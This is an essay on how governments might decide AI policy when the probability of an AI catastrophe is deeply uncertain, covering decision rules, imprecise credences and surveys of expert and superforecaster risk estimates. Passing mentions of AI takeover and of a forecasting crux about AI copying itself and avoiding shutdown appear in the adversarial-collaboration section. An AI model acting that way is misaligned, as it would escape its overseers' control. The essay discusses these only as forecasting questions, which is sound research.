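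Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The earlier safety measure, which costs 1 and halves *p*, fails this test because its benefit is far smaller than its cost when *p* is close to zero, although it would gain 19 if *p* were 20%. It would pass if it also reduced ordinary fraud by an amount worth 1.5. For measures that reduce *p*, the test is the maxmin rule applied to the difference a policy makes, with zero as the lowest probability in the set.

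A reader commenting on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. That seems fair, but building AI fails this requirement, just as never building it fails the original requirement that policies help if the risk is low. A government that imposed both requirements would have to decide which option is the default, to be abandoned only if there is a reason.

### Hidden probabilities

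Forecasters reply that a policy without stated probabilities still depends on unstated ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a claim about probability, and people disagree about what such words mean. In one exercise, 23 NATO officers attached very different probabilities to the same everyday phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They take this as evidence that numbers communicate badly. But the number also revealed the misunderstanding, which nobody would have noticed if Khan had only called herself an optimist.

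Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This claim is a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject.

A government that refuses to restrict AI reveals only that it treats the probability of catastrophe as below the break-even point, so the forecasters' reply doesn't prove that it must have a precise credence. Still, when officials call a risk too small to act on, it is reasonable to ask them roughly how large it would have to be to change their minds.

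### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would supplement the single probability with two other numbers. Belief in a catastrophe is the strength of the evidence that it will happen. Plausibility is whatever remains of 100% after subtracting the strength of the evidence that it won't. An analyst divides 100% into certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), so that

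belief = *C*, and plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*.

In a courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in Mustard's guilt is 80%. The plausibility of his guilt is 100%, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person, so the other 20% isn't evidence of innocence. For a star on Lohn's half-seen die, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

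Belief and plausibility look like the ends of a credal interval, and they often work that way when there is a single body of evidence. Suppose belief in an AI catastrophe is 0.12% and plausibility is 20%. Then catastrophe (*C*) gets 0.12%, no catastrophe (*N*) gets 80%, and ignorance (*I*) gets the remaining 19.88%. Lohn's formula for recovering a single probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*), gives 0.15%, so the government should build. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 10.06% from the same evidence, so the government should not build.

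The resemblance weakens when an analyst combines conflicting sources. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, and then how to handle any conflict between the experts.

| Reading of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Belief | Plausibility | Choice in the running example |
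|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None arises | 32% | 100% | Never build |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% | Depends on the rule |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Discard it and rescale (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% | Build |

If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 15% × 20%, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 85% × 80%, or 68%. The other 29% is conflict, which Yager's rule adds to ignorance. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and divides 3% by the remaining 71%. The result is 4.2%, less than either expert's figure, because Dempster's rule treats the experts as two separate sources of strong evidence for safety. Lohn therefore warns against always reading belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability.

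Experts on AI risk mostly know the same arguments, so they are hardly independent. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn describes a method that matches the geometric mean of odds when there is no ignorance. It gives 17.4% here, and at that figure the government should never build. Lohn admits that having several methods with such different results is an important shortcoming.

Belief and plausibility are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Lohn shows that a sceptic with a probability of 0.1% and a concerned forecaster with one of 25% could both have a belief of 0.05%. The sceptic would have strong evidence against catastrophe and be 50% ignorant, while the concerned forecaster would have almost no evidence against it and be 99.8% ignorant. Two such people would agree on the evidence for catastrophe, so they should discuss the evidence against it. It is not known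 whether real forecasters differ in this way, but policymakers could find out by asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as Lohn advises.

Lohn expects the answers to include some alarmingly high plausibilities, which may motivate stronger policies. A government that acted on plausibility alone would in effect be following maxmin, and would need a separate argument for being so cautious.

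### Scenarios before estimates

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta that scatters radioactive caesium for 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened. The insurers estimate their losses from property damage, closed businesses and injured workers without having to say how likely the attack is.

Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, underwriters would estimate its probability and cost, and the agency would publish the results and start on another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with an AI model's help and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. They want each story to identify decisions that could have prevented the disaster. In this one, the developer could have made the model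 refuse to help, and the laboratory could have kept the terrorist out. A government can learn this before anyone estimates a probability. The exercise also counters what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

Underwriters are meant to reintroduce probabilities, but they have no more records of AI catastrophes than anyone else. If they add up their estimates for separate scenarios, the total still leaves out every catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Scenario writing therefore seems better suited to choosing precautions than to deciding whether to build.

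### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Planners have met similar problems in climate policy. *Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, uses computer simulations to see how each policy performs in a large number of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate it with a study by Robalino and Lempert of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology:

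1. Robalino and Lempert built a model of how people choose energy technologies.
2. They selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions that the evidence did not rule out.
3. They varied the five assumptions that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in each future.
4. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well or badly. Combining a tax with subsidies could beat a tax alone if people's preferences varied and the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or taught people something as they adopted them.

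The analysis can stop there and leave the decision to officials. Lempert and colleagues often go further and recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures or probabilities. This avoids a weakness of maxmin and maximality, under which one extreme probability can override all the others.

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that "the widest range" brings probability back in, since someone has to measure the range. A related rule, the management scientist Martin Starr's domain criterion, favours the option that is best under the largest share of the probabilities. In the running example, building is best from 0.12% to 5%, which is about 25% of the interval from 0.12% to 20%, so the rule favours never building. Measured in log odds, the same stretch is about 71% of the interval, so the rule favours building. Choosing a scale therefore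 has the same effect as choosing how likely each value of *p* is.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that a measure of a range is a probability only if exactly one member of the range is correct. Many defenders of imprecise credences deny that any single member of the set is correct, so measuring the set needn't involve a probability. But the reply fails when planners count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. It also doesn't help planners choose between the two scales.

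Mogensen and Thorstad give a reason to look for a policy that is good enough in many cases rather than one that is best in many cases. They compare the probabilities in a set to voters. Suppose 60% of voters favour a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If someone adds a second plan with a slightly more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two subsidy plans, and the tax alone wins. This can't happen if people vote for every policy they find acceptable and their standard of acceptability stays fixed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to a regret standard, which shifts whenever someone adds an option.

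But the choice of a fixed standard can decide the matter. If an option is acceptable when its expected value is at least 0, never building is acceptable at every probability of catastrophe, while building is acceptable only up to 5%, so a government should refuse to build. If the standard is 1, never building is never acceptable, while building is acceptable up to 4.5%, so a government should build. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing, and point out that nobody has had time to see whether robust decision making leads to good results in the long run.

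### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen calls for "radical agnosticism" about AI. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a future that works, so people who argue about the subject long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He ends by urging society to "take the plunge".

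Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to infer from complete uncertainty that everything will be fine. If a 100-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, and we would still be right to worry. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that wouldn't make the chance of being killed 1%, since anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more harmless motives.

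Past cases don't help much either, because the estimate depends on the choice of cases. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced a human ancestor about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), complaining that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, China and the point that AI is coming anyway. The last complaint is fair. In his original post, Cowen imagined someone asking whether you would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and he answered that we can't stay on the ground because the world is about to change radically whatever we do.

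This argument is about the alternatives to building, and it doesn't depend on ignorance. Suppose that if a government refuses to build, a rival will build with the same chance of catastrophe, and the government will get only 4 of the 10 in benefits. Refusing is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 190*p*. Building is better by 6(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* below 100%, so the government doesn't need to know *p*. But it needs to know that refusing won't make a catastrophe less likely. If *p* is 10% when the government builds, refusing is better as long as it brings the chance below about 7.2%. Cowen is confident that China will press on and that international cooperation isn't an option, which amounts to a forecast that refusing won't reduce the chance.

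Ignorance doesn't support stopping either. Alexander says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which would make building worth −90 in the running example. But the 50% comes from dividing the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe. A longer list of outcomes would give a different number, which is the problem Alexander found with counting the aliens' motives. (Alexander's own estimate, after much thought, is 33%.) If *p* could be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected value of building ranges from 10 to −190. To reach a decision, a government has to add something, such as a weighting of the probabilities, an attitude to bad outcomes or a claim about what its rivals will do.

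### Building, pausing and paying for safety

None of these approaches gives a verdict on whether to build without an addition of this kind. They are more useful for decisions about safety spending. With the measure that costs 1 and halves *p*, building is worth 9 − 100*p*, so its expected value stays at or above 0 until *p* reaches 9%, compared with 5% without the measure. Building with the measure is acceptable at every probability at which building without it is acceptable, so nobody has to weigh the probabilities against each other. The same holds if the minimum acceptable expected value is raised to any level up to 8. Robust satisficing therefore favours a measure that Narayanan and Kapoor would reject because it is wasteful if the risk is negligible.

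A pause is harder to assess because it might backfire. Suppose it also costs 1. If the pause halves *p*, it extends the acceptable range to 9%, as the safety measure does. If it raises *p* by a quarter, the range shrinks to 3.6%. A government deciding whether to pause therefore still needs a probability, in the form of some idea of which effect the pause is more likely to have.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that forecasts of AI doom have no baseline without prevention efforts. People can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. But AI companies already make their systems controllable, partly because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy. A more modest conclusion is that a government could have a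 reliable probability of catastrophe and still not know how much a particular law would change it.

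## How far apart estimates of AI risk are

The 0.12% and 20% in the running example come from a group of 22 people. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together in 2023 because they disagreed, so the group can't show how common either view is. Larger surveys give a better idea, but they ask about different outcomes, by different dates and under different conditions, so two people answering different surveys can give very different numbers without disagreeing.

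### Surveys from 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It included a question about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for different scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

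| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the running example, building is worth 6 if the risk is 2% and −10 if it is 10%. Someone who accepted both risk figures for 2100, and thought progress had to be either slow or rapid, would build only if they put the chance of rapid progress below 37.5%. Two people could therefore accept all the numbers in the table and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

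Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

The institute's summary gives only medians for these questions, which don't show how far apart the experts are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured the spread in the first three waves, when 339 experts forecast such things as electricity use and drug sales. (Narayanan, who opposes basing policy on probabilities of extinction, is a co-author.) Each expert gave a median and a range, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%. For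 example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

Those waves didn't ask about catastrophe, where the same split would be hard to make. Forecasters can give a range for a quantity such as drug sales, but they normally give a single probability that a catastrophe will happen.

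People who work on existential risk tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The organisers had invited leading figures in the field, who mostly chose this work because they think the risk is high, so 25% is not a typical estimate among AI experts.

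The question was also open to interpretation. It covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Nobody answered below 5%, the break-even probability in the running example. If all the risk came from building advanced AI, none of the 59 respondents would have a reason to prefer building it, even though their estimates differ by up to 90 percentage points.

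### Different outcomes, dates and conditions

Public statements by individual researchers are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date.
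- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

One person could consistently hold all three views, for instance by thinking that regulation is as likely as not and would remove most of the risk.

Other estimates are harder to reconcile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of doom from AI of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and more than 95% from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also cautions that many experts give no date and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. David Thorstad, Mogensen's co-author on robust decision making, gave 0.00002% for doom from AI by 2070 when pressed for a number in 2021. Differences in dates and definitions seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

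Estimates rise quickly when they include smaller disasters. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The study counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

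The LEAP panel estimated the probability of an even smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters usually give much lower estimates of extinction than AI experts do, but their estimate here was higher. They evidently expect AI to do serious harm but doubt it would grow into a global catastrophe.

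### Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of questions

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The researchers all answered the same question, but it gave no date, so they may have had different time frames in mind. The median equals the break-even probability in the running example, so neither building nor refusing would have had a majority among them.

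Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk points out that the models are probably repeating what is in their training data, which may include published surveys of experts, so they shouldn't count as 241 further opinions. An official who consulted several chatbots could wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

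A different audience and a few changes in wording can greatly change estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted a question from the survey of researchers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the new question included a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", and people picked from bands instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates, and the comparison can't show which did.

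Researchers' answers can also be inconsistent as a group. In an earlier survey, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused by people failing to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. Different respondents answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but the results show that we can conclude little from a difference between 5% and 10%.

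The largest effect appeared among the public, in a test of question formats for the institute's 2022 tournament. When respondents were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 1.5 million. Since the second version changed both the format and the examples, it is unclear which mattered more. The question was about extinction from any cause, but there is no obvious reason why estimates for AI alone would be more stable.

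### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best place to look for disagreement that differences in the question can't explain. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered the same questions and explained their reasoning. They forecast both extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The medians for AI were:

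| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it is about 8 times as high. For 2100, the choice of outcome matters almost as much as the choice of group. The experts' median is 4 times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' is nearly 6 times as high. Of the four medians for 2100, only the experts' 12% for catastrophe is high enough to rule out building in the running example.

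Individual estimates within each group differed much more than the group medians did. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. Among superforecasters and experts from all fields combined, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

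Much of that factor of 100 billion comes from differences among tiny probabilities, which wouldn't change the decision in the running example. The range from one in a thousand to 37% is more troublesome, because building is worth 9.8 at one end and −64 at the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months for discussion and could earn money for persuasive arguments. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

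### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a smaller project, which produced the two estimates in the running example. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Many of the concerned experts were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. The groups were not meant to represent experts in general.

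Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that killed billions of people but left several million survivors in a rich economy would not count. A person who expects this kind of takeover could give a low estimate under this definition and a high one at the Summit on Existential Security.

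Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

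The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. For the median pair of participants, that was 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

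The two groups mostly had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, while the concerned group's were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither group would have learned much from AI's near-term effects on the economy.

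The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the fact that many species have died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

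The groups' estimates for the next thousand years almost converged. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This question has a later date and a broader outcome than the one about 2100, so the answers don't show how much each change contributed to the agreement. The dates of 2045 and 2450 suggest that timing accounts for much of it. For a government concerned with this century, though, a difference in timing is a real disagreement, and the gap between 0.12% and 20% remains.

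### The accuracy of the 2022 forecasts

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

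This doesn't clearly favour the people with higher estimates of risk. LEAP's experts do associate rapid progress with more danger, but superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

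The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, however, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of risk. The next set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

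## Whether the disagreement is noise or ambiguity

If ten people measure the same table, they will get slightly different results, and the average will probably be closer to the truth than most of the measurements. Estimates of AI risk might work the same way. If the disagreement is noise, there is a right answer, and each forecaster misses it by a different amount, as often too high as too low. A government could then use the middle estimate and largely ignore the spread.

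On the bias reading, there is also a right answer, but forecasters tend to miss it in the same direction. They may have learned the subject from the same few sources, or the people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Averaging more answers doesn't remove this shared error, just as averaging ten people's measurements wouldn't help if they all used the same stretched tape measure.

On the ambiguity reading, forecasters weigh the same evidence differently, and the evidence doesn't show that any of them is wrong. The spread in their forecasts then reflects how much the evidence leaves open, which is a reason for a government to hold an imprecise credence. Part of the disagreement in a single survey could be noise and part could be ambiguity.

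### What the right answer could be

It isn't obvious what would count as the right probability for an event that can happen only once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) refers to "the true p(doom)", while *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that nobody has access to an "objective" probability.

On the noise reading, the right answer can't be the outcome itself. By 2100 there either will or won't have been a catastrophe, so that answer would be 100% or 0%, and estimates that cluster around 1% or 5% are not scattered around either figure. The right answer could instead be a physical chance, like the chance that an atom will decay within an hour. But any such chance of an AI catastrophe would depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, including the decision of the government that wants to know the number.

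If the disagreement is noise, the estimates scatter around a correct number, and the best candidate for that number is the probability that the available evidence supports. Some philosophers hold the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to a claim. If they are right, and that attitude is a precise credence, then forecasters who share their evidence but give different numbers can't all be correct. Savage's axioms are the main argument for precise credences, but Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, quote his remark that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. If Savage was right, there may be no single number for the estimates to scatter around.

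Waiting won't settle which probability the evidence supported. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, both groups in the running example will have seen the outcome they thought more likely.

### An example with 100 forecasters

Treating the disagreement as noise rather than ambiguity can change the decision. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their median estimate is 1%, and the log odds of their estimates follow a bell curve whose standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten in the odds. About two-thirds of the estimates therefore fall between 0.1% and 9.2%.

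If their errors are independent, what matters is how precisely the answers locate the centre:

1. The odds at 1% are 1/99, or about 0.0101. The base-10 logarithm of that is −2.00.
2. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of forecasters, or 1/√100 = 0.1.
3. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the centre, from about −2.19 to −1.80.
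4. Converted back to probabilities, that is 0.64% to 1.6%.

The whole range is below the break-even probability of 5%, and building is worth between 8.7 and 6.9. The government should build.

If the answers are rival reasonable views, the relevant range is the spread of those views, and the middle 80% run from about 0.05% to 16%. Building is worth 9.9 at the low end and −22 at the high end, so the choice depends on the decision rule. Asking 10,000 forecasters would shrink the range for the centre to between 0.96% and 1.05%, but the middle 80% of views would be spread as widely as before.

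A shared bias is harder to deal with because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the spread unchanged, so the bias doesn't show up in the answers. If the forecasters share an error with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.25, the 95% range for the right answer widens to between 0.19% and 5%, which reaches the break-even probability. Selection could distort the results more. If only the 40 most worried forecasters had replied, the median would have been 6.6%, and the survey would have looked more reliable because their answers would have been closer together.

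The choice of reading affects even the single best estimate. Someone who gives each of the 100 views an equal chance of being right should use the arithmetic mean of those views, about 5.8%. At that probability, building is worth about −1.5, although three-quarters of the forecasters gave estimates at which it would be worthwhile.

### What each reading predicts

| | Noise | Bias | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
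| Discussion | Estimates move towards the middle | Little movement among like-minded people | People understand each other but stay apart |
| Shared information | The spread narrows | People who lacked it all move the same way | Both sides update and a gap remains |
| Camps | None | Camps follow training, recruitment or friendship | Camps follow views about which evidence to trust |
| Wording | More scatter, same median | The median shifts | Answers shift if people have no settled number |
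| Track records | Better forecasters are nearer the middle | Better forecasters lean to one side | Both sides do about equally well |

If the disagreement is noise, discussion should shrink it. When forecasters' errors are independent and about the same size, each forecaster's number is as informative as any other, so a forecaster who learns the other numbers should move most of the way to the middle.

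That did not happen in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, so the groups closed 8% of the gap on a log scale. Some of this movement had other causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about scatter within each camp, but independent errors are a poor explanation of the gap between the camps.

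The participants' reasons fit the ambiguity reading fairly well. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting, but said they would change their minds if real AI systems showed dangerous abilities. Careful people often differ on how far to trust a long argument that nobody has tested.

There are also signs of bias. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks people would mostly take a colleague's change of mind as evidence of surprising new information, but it hasn't ruled out conformity.

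Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Field also found two polarised camps. Some low estimates might rise if those experts learned more. But experts may also be unfamiliar with the ideas because they find the danger implausible and so have less reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity can't explain the doubts of the sceptics in the collaboration, who knew the other side's arguments well.

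Profession doesn't seem to explain the camps either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, though their questions were about AI's progress and effects, not catastrophe. They also found nearly equal amounts of uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them. Independent errors would produce roughly this result if experts knew how large their own errors were. But a bias shared by the whole panel would not show up in either amount.

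*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a more direct check, using experts' estimates of how much AI would help ransomware attackers. If experts far from the group's average take the disagreement as a sign that they may be wrong, they should give wide ranges. Some did, while others appeared to be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

The wording of a question changes the public's answers by more than noise can explain. Random errors would have scattered the answers around similar medians, but in the institute's test of question formats the medians differed by a factor of more than a million. Most of those respondents probably had no settled credence to report.

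Forecasters' track records are mixed evidence. Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 short-term questions had no clear link to estimates of long-term risk. This fits the ambiguity reading, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with so few questions. But the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, which suggests that the short-term forecasts contained plenty of noise.

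Noise therefore explains the disagreement on short-term questions and probably much of the scatter within each camp, but not the gap between 0.12% and 20%. It is unclear from the evidence whether that gap comes from bias or from reasonable differences in weighting. This matters less than one might expect for the decision to build, because a bias of unknown size and direction can also leave a range of probabilities that contains 5%.

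### From disagreement to imprecise credences

Elkin and Wheeler argue that some disagreements between epistemic peers should lead them to adopt imprecise credences. Epistemic peers are people with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. The argument relies on two principles. When peers settle a disagreement, the result should stay within the range of their opinions. And if they all think one fact is irrelevant to another, the result should preserve that judgement.

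Averaging satisfies the first principle but violates the second. In Elkin and Wheeler's example, two meteorologists disagree about whether it will rain in Riga tomorrow and whether a biased coin will land heads today. Both think the two events are independent.

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meteorologist | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Second meteorologist | 60% | 55% | 33% |
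| Average | 40% | 47.5% | 20.5% |

If the coin were irrelevant to the weather, the average chance of both heads and rain would be 40% × 47.5%, or 19%. It is 20.5%, so someone using the averages would put the chance of rain at 51% after heads and 45% after tails. They should therefore be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler consider absurd.

They propose that both meteorologists adopt the set containing the two original probability functions. The coin is irrelevant under each function, and the credal interval for rain runs from 40% to 55%. Each meteorologist would then pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and would sell one for no less than 55 cents. Each does so out of caution, because a peer's refusal to pay more than 40 cents is a sign that 55 cents may be too much.

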